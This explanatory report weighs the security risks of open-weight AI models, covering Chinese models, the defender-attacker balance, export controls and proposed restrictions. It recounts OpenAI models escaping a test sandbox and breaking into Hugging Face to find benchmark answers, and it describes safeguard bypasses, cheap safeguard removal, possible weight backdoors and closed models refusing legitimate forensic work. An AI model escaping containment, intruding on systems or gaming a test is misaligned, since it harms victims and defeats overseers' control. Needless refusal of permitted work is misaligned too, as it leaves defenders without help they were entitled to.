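Someone who sends confidential files to DeepSeek has to trust the company's security and accept that it operates under Chinese law. Running the downloaded weights locally removes that dependence, but the model keeps what it learned in training, as CrowdStrike's tests of R1 showed. CAISI also found in 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did. A text-only model can mislead readers this way even with no connection to China.

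Country of origin is nevertheless a poor guide to a particular model's behavior. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. CAISI's hijacking results also differed greatly between two Chinese models, R1-0528 and GLM-5.2. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) compares DeepSeek with the model from Elon Musk's company xAI and argues that an American developer can also build in a political slant.

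The House committee compares Chinese models to equipment from Huawei, the Chinese company whose products American networks had to remove at a cost of billions. The comparison is a useful warning about dependence, because a company that builds its products on a model may find it expensive to replace. The committee also points out that people can rename and adapt a model until its origin is hard to trace. The comparison is weaker for espionage. A manufacturer may be able to reach network equipment through updates or remote maintenance, but DeepSeek has no connection to a copy of its weights on somebody else's machine. A backdoor planted in the weights could do damage only through tools the model can use or through a careless user.

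The committee also drew on a September 2026 advisory in which NSA, CISA and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai and two other companies of training their models on vast numbers of answers extracted from American models. The accusation is serious, but it isn't evidence that the companies planted faults in the weights.

A developer under pressure from a hostile government could still plant a backdoor that current scanners might miss. This is a good reason for a power company to be wary of connecting a Chinese model to its control systems, but a much weaker reason to avoid using the same model offline to edit letters, where the most harm it could do is write a bad letter.

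## Whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers

When a developer publishes a model, both a bank's security team and the people trying to attack the bank can use it. Supporters of open weights argue that defenders gain more from this than attackers do. Their best-known statement is NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter with 25 signatories dated 24 July 2026. It appeared amid reports that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

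Most of the letter is about cost, competition and customers' control over their data. Its security case is short and has three premises:

1. Attackers use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability.
2. A few closed providers are single points of failure, and their models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect.
3. When many people can examine a model, they find and fix more of its faults.

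The signatories accept that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They think a ban would be the wrong response. But even if all three premises are true, attackers could still gain more than defenders, because none of the premises compares the two sides' gains.

Many of the signatories would profit from wider use of open models. Nvidia makes the chips that run them, and Dell sells the servers. Hugging Face distributes the files, and Meta, IBM and Mistral have released open models. Box and Replit sell software that uses AI, so cheap models lower their costs. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit, has less to sell. Dario Amodei, the leading critic of the letter's security claims, runs Anthropic, which sells access to closed models. Because both sides have a commercial interest, the evidence matters more than who presents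 it.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

Between 9 and 13 July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's servers. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agent got in through a malicious dataset that made one of the company's machines run code. It then collected passwords and other credentials and moved into several internal systems. The company found no sign that the agent had altered any public models.

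The agent left a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse it with leading closed models, which meant sending them real attack commands and exploit code. The providers' safeguards blocked these requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and that they refused a large part of the work. Hugging Face then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and finished the analysis in hours, though such work would usually take days.

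At that point Hugging Face didn't know who had attacked it. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the attackers were its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills on a benchmark called ExploitGym, with their refusals reduced and the usual filters switched off. The models escaped from the isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, then broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers.

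Closed models carried out the attack on Hugging Face, and an open model helped the company investigate it. A ban on open weights would not have prevented the intrusion and could have deprived Hugging Face of the tool it used. However, OpenAI had switched off the closed models' safeguards, which an ordinary criminal cannot do. A criminal would need a jailbreak or an open model, so the case is a poor guide to what most attackers would use.

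It also suggests that defenders don't always need a model as good as the attacker's. GLM-5.2 was almost certainly much worse at hacking than the models under investigation, but it was good enough to make sense of their logs. A weaker model is more of a handicap when defenders are trying to find a flaw before an attacker does, because that job is harder.

### Would vetted access have been enough?

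Vetted access would probably have solved the refusal problem if Hugging Face had arranged it in advance. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a verification programme that was already running in May and lets security professionals work without some of the usual safeguards. OpenAI has a similar programme and added Hugging Face to it after the attack. Members can use a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer restrictions on cyber work, according to Fortune (2026).

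A company that hasn't applied for vetted access beforehand may have to wait for approval while the attacker is still inside its network. This attack ran over a weekend. Vetted access also wouldn't have kept the data private. The logs referred to live credentials, and if Hugging Face had used OpenAI's service, it would have sent those credentials to OpenAI, whose models had just stolen them.

Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable local model tested and ready before an incident, but says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. SANS, a security training organisation, gives the same advice and thinks attackers are probably already using open models to avoid providers' restrictions.

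Many victims would find this advice hard to follow, because GLM-5.2 is too large for an ordinary computer. Hugging Face already had suitable hardware. One reader of the disclosure asked whether Qwen3.6-27B, which fits on a single gaming graphics card when compressed to 4 bits per weight, would be good enough for a smaller company. If it isn't, small companies will have to rely on outside help whether or not larger models are open.

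This single case shows that safeguards can obstruct legitimate defence and that an open model can be a useful alternative. Showing that defenders gain more overall would also require a reliable count of the attacks that open models make possible, which nobody has.

### The US order of June 2026

A month before the intrusion, defenders lost access to two closed models for a different reason. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for public use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to trusted partners. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company disabled both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check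 customers' nationality immediately.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration. A senior government official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* blamed the controls on the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem.

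Within days of the order, more than 50 security leaders had signed a letter arguing that it would make flaws harder to find and fix while hackers could use other tools, according to Reuters' *Cyber leaders urge US to lift curbs on Anthropic’s security models* (2026). Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that the letter had nearly 150 signatures by 16 June.

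On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned to the public the next day with a new filter, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless coding requests more often. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had seen Amazon's findings, had warned that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders. About two weeks later, Fable refused much of Hugging Face's forensic work, though it is unclear whether the new filter was the cause.

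The order supports the worry about dependence on a few providers. With one letter, the government took a tool away from customers around the world in an evening, while anyone with a copy of Kimi K2.7 could keep using that model. Switching to another American provider is only partial protection, because the US government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). CyberScoop quotes Christopher Padilla, a former US export control official, on "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

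The suspension did limited damage, though, because it lasted less than three weeks and customers could still use Anthropic's other models and those of its competitors. Open models also come from only a few leading developers. If those developers stopped publishing, existing copies would keep working but gradually fall behind.

The same episode also illustrates the case against open weights. If Amazon's researchers had found a way to make Fable carry out devastating attacks, shutting it down the same evening would have been the right response, and nobody could do that with a published model. Central control makes a hosted model a single point of failure, but it also allows someone to stop a dangerous one. How to weigh that risk against that benefit depends partly on whether one expects governments and companies to use their control well. In June, the government used it over flaws that cheaper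 models could find.

The signatories also object that outsiders can't see closed models fail. Hugging Face did detect the failure in its own case, because it was the victim. OpenAI says its security team also discovered the unusual activity, but Forlini cites a Reuters report that OpenAI learned its models were responsible only after Hugging Face went public. If Reuters is right, even the developer of a closed model can lose track of what the model is doing.

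### What examiners can learn from weights

The signatories compare open weights with open-source software, where public scrutiny has helped people find and fix flaws. The comparison only partly works. A programmer can see that a line of source code fails to check a password, correct it and send the correction to every user, but nobody can tell from a model's weights what it will do with a given prompt. Researchers mostly find out by running the model, which outsiders can also do with a closed one. For example, Amazon's researchers got past Fable's safeguards without having its weights.

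Having the weights still helps researchers examine a model. They can test a version that doesn't change, without the provider's filters, study the model's internal activity, and retrain it to see how dangerous it could become, all without needing the developer's permission. CrowdStrike's tests of DeepSeek-R1 relied on this kind of access.

Repairing a model is harder than finding its faults, because the developer usually has to retrain it and people may keep using the faulty copies. Someone who discovers how to remove a safeguard can also publish the method. In the reply Anthropic published, Amodei rejects the claim that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and thinks the opposite is at least as likely. Neither side offers measurements. Research on filtering training data gives each side some support. Its methods are public, so anyone can build on them, but the resulting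 safeguards still fail after enough retraining.

### The head start from Project Glasswing

Defenders can also get a powerful model before the public does. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations early access to Mythos Preview so they could fix important software before attackers had a comparable model. In June, Anthropic announced about 150 more participants (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

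By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model.

Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model rated 6,202 of its findings high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,587 were real flaws, of which 1,094 were high or critical. The code was already public, but that had not been enough to get these flaws fixed. The projects had lacked affordable expert review, which a model can provide whether its weights are open or closed.

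Repairs have been much slower. By 22 May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws reported to them. Some, already overloaded, asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's records, with only 217 marked as fixed. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but only 15 fixes. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

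VulnCheck is a security vendor, and its count must leave out many repairs that partners made to their own software, since Mozilla's 271 alone exceed the total. The security expert Bruce Schneier complains that outsiders can't judge the project properly because Anthropic withholds the details (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). Some secrecy is unavoidable while the flaws remain open to attack. But even read generously, these figures suggest that finding flaws early is of limited use if nobody has time to fix them.

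The head start over open models was also short. About four months after Mythos Preview appeared, Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, which came close to it at developing exploits. Whether four months is enough depends on how quickly defenders can act:

months exposed = month when the defence is in place − month when attackers are ready

with zero exposure if the defence comes first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each side needs one month with a new model to find a weakness, and that defenders then need two months to write a fix and get users to install it. Month 0 is when defenders receive the model.

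| Case | Attackers ready | Defence in place | Months exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw, both sides get the model together | Month 1 | Month 3 | 2 |
| Software flaw, defenders get it four months earlier | Month 5 | Month 3 | 0 |
| Same head start, with a six-month queue for fixes | Month 5 | Month 9 | 4 |
| New virus, same head start, two years to build a defence | Month 5 | Month 25 | 20 |

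The head start still helps when there is a queue, because without it users would be exposed for eight months instead of four. It is less useful to defenders the developer hasn't chosen, such as the many small companies that run their own software. A developer of open weights can also give defenders a head start by letting them use the model before publication, as Z.ai did for two weeks with GLM-5.3. Under the table's assumptions, a two-week head start would shorten the exposure from two months to a month and a half.

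### Why biology may favour attackers

The virus in the table is Amodei's main example of how wide access could help attackers more than defenders. A sufficiently capable model might help someone turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus much faster than anyone could build a defence. Amodei compares this with Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to develop COVID-19 vaccines. Regulators authorised the first vaccines about a year after scientists identified the coronavirus, but vaccinating even half the world's population took roughly another year. The table understates the defenders' difficulty because it assumes they know in advance which virus to prepare for.

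The claim that defenders need the same abilities as attackers is much stronger for software than for biology. A programmer has to find a flaw before fixing it, and a model that helps an attacker find it can also help the programmer. The fix can then go to millions of devices at almost no cost. Knowing how to make a virus more dangerous helps much less in protecting people from it. A model might speed up the design of a vaccine, but people still have to test it, manufacture billions of doses and inject them one at a time.

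Almost every organisation has software to protect, so any vetting programme will miss many that need help. Far fewer laboratories need detailed help with dangerous viruses, so a provider could realistically check each one. They might still be refused by mistake or lose access through a government order, as Anthropic's customers did. Those are real drawbacks, but interrupted research is easier to recover from than a pandemic.

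There are two good replies to Amodei. First, the danger depends on a model being "sufficiently capable", and trials have not yet shown that models help novices much in the laboratory. Second, governments can prepare some biological defences before they know which virus they face. Stockpiling masks and improving the air in buildings would slow many different outbreaks. But few places have prepared on the scale a severe pandemic would require, and publishing a model does nothing to speed that up. Amodei presents the asymmetry as a worry to settle by testing models before release.

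In software, wide access doesn't always help defenders more than attackers. Hospital scanners and factory controllers can run for years without updates, so newly discovered flaws may stay open that long. Publishing a fix can also reveal the flaw to attackers, as with GLM-5.3's exploits for Firefox. Wide access helps defenders most when they can repair the software themselves and deliver the update quickly.

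Fraud is a more likely use for a small text-only model, and defenders can respond to it quickly in some ways but only slowly in others. An email provider can update its filters for every customer at once and test them on scams generated with the same open models. But when a convincing message gets past the filters, the recipient has to recognise it, and teaching millions of people to spot a new kind of scam takes far longer than updating a filter.

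## What a restriction could cover and which harms it would reach

Governments can restrict open-weight models by forbidding developers to publish them, companies to build on them, or individuals to keep copies. The groups that are easiest to regulate, such as government contractors and large companies, are also the least likely to rob a bank or make a weapon, so a measure that is easy to enforce may not prevent the harms people fear most.

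The table compares the main options. "Hosting" can mean offering the file for download or running the model for customers, and a rule could cover either.

| Measure | Whom it binds | Enforcement once copies exist | Harms it could reach | Cost to lawful users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on private possession or use | Anyone with a copy | Very weak without searching people's devices | Some casual misuse | Loss of private, offline use |
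| Ban on business use of foreign models | Companies | Fairly strong, through records and audits | Bias, hidden faults and dependence | Higher prices and replacement work |
| Government procurement ban | Agencies and contractors | Strong, through contracts and inspections | The same harms inside government | Fewer products to choose from |
| Limit on publishing weights | Developers | None for models already published | Misuse of future models | Loss of new models |
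| Limit on hosting | Download sites and cloud companies | Moderate, but private copies remain | Misuse by people without large servers | Harder access for small organisations |
| Mandatory testing above a threshold | Developers of capable models | None unless the test comes before release | Severe misuse of future models | Delay, and the loss of models that fail |
| Export controls and blacklists | Exporters and companies that deal with listed firms | Strong for chips and hosted models, weak for public files | Foreign developers' ability to train new models | Lost customers and suppliers |
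| Disclosure and inventory rules | Companies | Moderate, through audits | Hidden dependence and slow repair of faults | Paperwork and bad publicity |

### Bans on private copies

Senator Josh Hawley came close to proposing a ban on private copies in January 2025 with the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act. The bill, which has not become law, would prohibit importing Chinese AI technology or intellectual property. Its wording is broad enough that downloading DeepSeek's weights could count as importing them. It takes its penalties from export-control law, which allows up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations.

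A ban on possessing open-weight models would be very difficult to enforce against individuals. A person can rename a model file, copy it to a memory stick and run it on a disconnected laptop, so the police would have to search devices or monitor downloads on a large scale. Prosecutors would more likely add a possession charge after the police had caught someone for another crime. That might lengthen a fraudster's sentence, but it would rarely prevent the fraud.

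A ban limited to Chinese models would also leave American ones available. Someone who wanted help writing scam messages could switch to gpt-oss, while a researcher studying bias in DeepSeek's models would have no substitute. A ban on all open-weight models would cover the American ones too, but it would also take private, offline AI away from everyone who obeyed it.

### Bans on business use

Companies are much easier to regulate because they keep records, sign contracts and employ people who might report a violation. In July 2026, as Moonshot announced Kimi K3, US officials discussed how to discourage companies from using Chinese models. ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), drawing on a report by Axios, described a mix of regulatory pressure, limits on government purchasing and cybersecurity warnings instead of a broad ban. Other reports suggested that some officials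 wanted a ban, which prompted the industry's open letter.

A source close to the administration told Axios that leading AI laboratories or their allies ask for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months (cited in Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*). Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban.

A ban on business use could protect a company's customers from faults in a model. Airbnb's customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen handle about 80,000 interactions with guests and hosts a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), an account of part of the House committees' investigation. A bias or backdoor in Qwen could affect many people. But American companies host the models for Airbnb, so Alibaba doesn't receive the conversations.

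The difficulty of replacing a model depends on how a company uses it. DoorDash told the committees that it had put 25 families of Chinese models to "non-trivial" use, which it defined as at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs. It said replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but it could move most other uses almost immediately. DoorDash has some reason to play down its dependence, but its answer suggests that a ban with a long transition period would be expensive for a few products and a minor inconvenience for the rest.

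Brookings adds that bans weaken the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation from other countries. It compares such bans to US tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it blames for higher prices. These are economic costs, and a large enough security benefit could outweigh them.

The security benefit looks small if the aim is to stop attacks. Dario Amodei argues on Anthropic's behalf that bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, so a ban on those businesses does nothing about cyber or biological attacks. This is mostly right, and the Korean bank hacker would not have followed American procurement rules. But a ban that also covered American cloud companies would leave criminals with fewer places to rent access to a large model, although they could still use a host in another country.

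### The House committees' recommendations

Two committees of the US House of Representatives published their joint report on Chinese models on 20 November 2026. The House Committee on Homeland Security and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party made 12 recommendations, in five groups: building an American alternative, knowing which models are running, sharing information about threats, punishing illicit extraction from American models, and setting lasting rules with allies. Smalley and Bot Mutiny describe the main proposals:

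- an initiative to build American open-weight models
- a standard for recording where a model comes from
- an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product
- a ban on Chinese models in federal systems and federal contract work, with a narrow process for waivers
- a ban on Chinese models in high-risk functions of critical infrastructure
- systematic evaluation of Chinese models

The proposals have no legal force. None of those listed would stop an ordinary company from using Qwen for customer service or a person from downloading it. The committees' chairmen also asked President Trump to give American open-weight developers access to federal computing resources and to tell agencies to use their products, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. A bill that Congress was advancing in September would also promote American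 open models, and would publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

A federal procurement ban is the easiest item on the committees' list to enforce, because agencies control their own computers and can write conditions into contracts. In June 2025 John Moolenaar, who chairs the select committee, and its senior Democrat introduced a bill for such a ban, the No Adversarial AI Act. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reported that the bill would bar agencies from buying or using models from companies with ties to the Chinese Communist Party or other foreign adversaries, unless Congress and the White House budget office approved. Moolenaar was still recommending a federal ban seventeen months later.

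Reuters found in September that a US federal website used an Alibaba model to let people search proposed regulations, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Searching public documents is fairly harmless, but a blanket procurement ban would treat it the same as using a Chinese model in an agent with access to tax records.

Applied to contract work, the ban could reach much further than government offices. Anysphere, the maker of the programming tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. If the rule covered any Chinese model a contractor used on a federal job, a small software firm might have to change its programming tools to keep the contract. The cost would depend on the waivers.

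The critical infrastructure proposal targets the danger more closely because it restricts models based on the function they perform, though its drafters would have to define "high-risk functions" carefully. It would not stop a criminal from using the same model to attack a power company.

### Disclosure and inventories

The US Treasury and the White House science office have discussed making companies such as Airbnb state on their websites that they use Chinese models. AsiaOne describes this as a way to discourage use of the models without new restrictions that could anger industry or Beijing. It reported on 20 November that it was unclear whether the idea was gaining support or would become a formal rule, and that officials had so far not restricted or punished Chinese AI companies.

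Customers would learn very little about risk from a bare list of companies that use Chinese models. Airbnb says it uses only a limited number of Chinese models, all through approved American providers. Thomson Reuters says it substantially retrained its copy of Qwen and runs it entirely on its own infrastructure. A company that sent customer records to a service in China could appear on the same list as these two. Customers would learn more if companies also had to disclose where each model runs, what data it receives and what it can do without approval.

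An AI bill of materials, which is an inventory of the models in each product, is more useful for security. Suppose researchers discover a backdoor in one version of Qwen. A company with a good inventory can look up which of its products contain that version and disconnect them the same day, instead of having to ask every team and supplier, some of whom may not know what they bought. The inventory shortens the time the backdoor can do damage, though it doesn't prevent the backdoor.

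However, the inventory depends on suppliers being honest and well informed. According to the committees, the origin of Composer 2 became public only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. They also report that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on the leading model-sharing site over the preceding year. Those downloads required no contract with the developer, so there are no sales records to check an inventory against. Disclosure rules are therefore likely to work best on large companies that already keep good records, and to miss home users and criminals entirely.

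### Export controls, blacklists and sanctions

An export control requires a company to get a licence before it supplies something to foreigners. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered such a control on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Lawfare, this was the first time the United States had applied an export control to an AI model instead of the chips used for training. Anthropic could comply the same evening because both models ran on servers it controlled.

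The next day Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone in the world to download, and the US government had no similar power over those files. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights, but only if governments apply them at the right points in the supply chain.

The export controls that the Biden administration introduced in January 2025 also did not cover published weights. They applied only to the weights of some advanced closed models, as Just Security explains, and the Commerce Department began to rescind them that May. American export law generally excludes information that is already public. Just Security argues that controls on open models would be porous, and that governments should instead judge the risk of each model and choose a suitable form of release.

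Computer chips are a better target because nobody can copy them. Amodei wants the US to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to stop others from smuggling them in. A chip shortage makes it harder to train the next model and to serve a large model to many users. It does nothing about weights that are already public, and relatively little to stop someone from running a small model on their own computer.

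The Entity List, a Commerce Department blacklist, also mainly restricts supplies. American companies need a licence to send controlled goods or technology to a listed firm, which is different from receiving a free file that the firm made. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, is already on the list, yet Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate its own intrusion, and NIST's researchers downloaded and tested the model. This suggests that listing other Chinese AI laboratories would not block American access to their technology. ChinaTechNews, which reported that the department considered listing several of them in 2025, said that it effectively would.

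Financial sanctions could go further by forbidding Americans to deal with a company at all. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that both sanctions and Entity List designations were "on the table". Sanctions could stop Americans from paying Moonshot for its API or negotiating a commercial licence. It is less certain that they could stop someone from using weights that are already public, because American sanctions law exempts informational materials and no court has settled whether model weights qualify.

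### The advisory on distillation

Bessent made his threat in response to distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's outputs. For example, a developer could send a closed model a million programming problems, keep the answers that pass automatic tests, and train its own model to reproduce them. The new model acquires some of the original's skill at a fraction of the cost of developing it from scratch. Companies also routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones.

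In their joint advisory of 8 September 2026, NSA, CISA and the FBI accused six leading Chinese developers of doing this to American models on an industrial scale, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The House committees say the developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the models' answers. The advisory is not binding, but it can help closed providers recognise suspicious customers. They can then check identities, limit the number of requests and close accounts that appear to be working together.

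These measures would protect American companies' investment and might slow the improvement of open-weight models. They would affect misuse only indirectly, by giving defenders more time before attackers have a comparable model, and nobody could remove skills that an open model had already acquired. Users of closed models would face stricter identity checks, and companies would probably close the accounts of some researchers by mistake when they collect a model's answers for legitimate reasons.

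The time the measures would gain depends on how much Chinese models rely on distillation. Amodei thinks distillation can bring China to within a few months of the American frontier. Uren cites two sceptics. Dean Ball of OpenAI didn't think distillation could account for Kimi K3's performance, and the researcher Nathan Lambert thinks changes in training are making it less important. Ball's doubts are more persuasive because OpenAI has a commercial interest in complaining about distillation. If the sceptics are right, Chinese developers would still have strong models even if the measures were perfectly enforced.

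### Limits on publishing and hosting

A restriction is easiest to enforce before publication, when the developer still has the only copy. In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration recommended monitoring open-weight models rather than limiting their publication, and the government now does some of this monitoring. CAISI has tested GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, but the tests gave it no power to stop either model's release.

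America's newer system for checking models before release excludes open-weight models. An executive order of 2 June 2026 led to a voluntary framework under which developers let the government test advanced models for cyber risks. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported in August that the framework would concentrate on the leading products of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by China's state news agency Xinhua based on American press accounts, says the order allows the government access up to 30 days before release and that open models might face review later if their capabilities advanced enough.

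The framework's text is not public. Bot Mutiny reports that the government, in a freedom-of-information lawsuit, has refused to release a seven-page version dated 31 July. The reported exemption for open models removes the check where it would matter most, because nobody can recall an open model, though the exemption makes some sense if open models are weaker than the closed ones under review.

An American limit on publishing would also miss many of the strongest open models, because they come from China. The US government could instead pressure American companies that host these models. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, mentions reports that officials were considering an order that would make American firms liable for hosting Chinese models. Such an order could cover websites that distribute model files, cloud companies that run the models for customers, or both.

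Removing model files from American websites would mostly inconvenience people who follow the rules, since other sites would keep copies. Controls on companies that run models are more promising against cyber attacks, because the strongest open models need expensive servers. These companies can check who their customers are and stop an attack in progress.

Without banning the model, a rule could require hosts to verify customers, keep logs for a limited time and respond to reports of abuse, as many already do voluntarily. Lawful customers would lose some privacy. The rule would not affect anyone who runs the model on their own hardware, whether a lawful user, a criminal group with servers or a fraudster with a laptop.

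### What China could do

Beijing has more power over new open-weight models than Washington does, because it governs the companies that make most of the best ones. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, has no doubt that the Chinese government could stop these companies from releasing weights, by legal or other means. The government had allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so officials presumably considered the risks of releasing them acceptable.

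In a July 2026 speech, China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for openness, which some observers took as a firm commitment to open weights. Webster points out that the speech also called for security and controllability, and thinks Beijing hasn't decided how to balance these with openness. Open releases bring Chinese companies attention, investment and foreign users, and put pressure on American rivals' prices.

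Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change Beijing's mind. A dissident who ran a powerful model privately would still have to reach other people through platforms that identify and monitor their users. A cyber threat to Chinese interests is a more plausible reason for a crackdown. Uren similarly argues that the government is unlikely to remain comfortable with companies publishing ever more powerful models whose safeguards are easy to remove.

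By July, Beijing was reportedly considering export controls on Chinese AI, including open weights. In November, the House committees repeated that it had reportedly considered restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models. *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* (Fedasiuk, 2026) also predicts that the strongest Chinese models will stop being freely downloadable. Moonshot had still published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro by 4 November. That release is better evidence of current policy than the reports are, though it is weak evidence of whether the next generation of models will be open.

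By a rough calculation, open-weight models would stop improving for about 84 days if Chinese developers stopped publishing theirs and American developers kept their pace. That is how much further Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, is behind the closed frontier than Kimi K3.1 Pro. Once an American model caught up with Kimi, open-weight models would continue to improve, but about six months behind the closed frontier instead of three. The delay would help defenders who can repair software quickly, but it would give anyone preparing for a pandemic very little extra time.

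China could also forbid exports while allowing release at home, though one person could undo this by sending the model file abroad. Licences already impose a partial restriction. The House committees report that new ones require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. This requirement lets a developer earn money from a company like Airbnb but gives no protection against someone who ignores licences.

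### The European exemption and where it ends

The European Union's AI Act regulates open weights without banning them. It normally requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties if they publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The copyright and training-data duties still apply.

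The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines do not count a licence as "free and open-source" if it forbids commercial use or requires users above a certain size to get special permission. The Chinese licences that require large users to negotiate would therefore probably not qualify, even though anyone can download the weights.

The exemption also ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which means that its capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU. The developer then has to test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, though a developer can contest this. A common estimate of the number is:

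training calculations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A model with 104 billion active parameters, the number in Kimi K3, would reach the limit after training on about 16 trillion tokens. A 12-billion-parameter model that fits on a laptop would need about 139 trillion. Developers now commonly train large models on tens of trillions of tokens, so the biggest open models probably lose the exemption while laptop models keep it.

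The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026 and can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A recall would cover only the copies that the developer or a cooperative website controls, not those that people have already downloaded. The Commission could still pressure a developer with business in Europe before its next release.

The EU AI Act barely affects people who run models at home, because it puts no duties on individuals who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. People who modify a model usually avoid a developer's duties too, because the Commission's guidelines treat them as a new developer only if they use more than about a third of the original training computation. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the House report, removing the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model cut its refusals from about 95% to between 3%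 and 6%, at an estimated cost of $4,400. That cost is far below a third of the cost of training the model.

### Testing every sufficiently capable model

Anthropic set out its policy on open-weight models on 27 July 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes those without dangerous capabilities as a public good. He asks for mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models before release, whether open or closed. The tests would cover cyber attacks, biological weapons and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). Amodei also praises recent industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

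Amodei's first concern is that an authoritarian government could build the most powerful AI and use it for military dominance or repression. Misuse comes second. Whether a model's weights are open is irrelevant to the first concern, which explains why Amodei puts chip controls and action against distillation ahead of rules for open weights.

Anthropic sells closed models and would gain if open competitors disappeared, so its opposition to a ban is more credible. It would also gain from chip controls and measures against distillation, which slow Chinese rivals. The testing proposal is less costly to Anthropic because it already tests its models and could spread the expense over many customers.

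The same test would also affect open and closed developers differently. If a closed model gave dangerous biological advice, its developer could pass by adding a filter. The developer of an open-weight model would have to change the model itself or not publish it. This reflects a real difference in risk, but a neutral rule could still block many more open releases than closed ones.

A threshold based on training compute is easy to check before training finishes, but it only roughly tracks what a model can do. GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's score for developing exploits, apparently with the same base model. Laptop models have also improved greatly while staying small. A lower threshold would cover more of them, but also many harmless models whose developers may not be able to afford the tests.

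A capability limit targets the danger more directly, but which models it covers depends on the test. A limit of 50% on ExploitBench would have covered GLM-5.3 but not Kimi K3, even though Kimi K3 once completed all of AISI's simulated network attack. Regulators would therefore need several tests, and developers would have a reason to score just under the limit.

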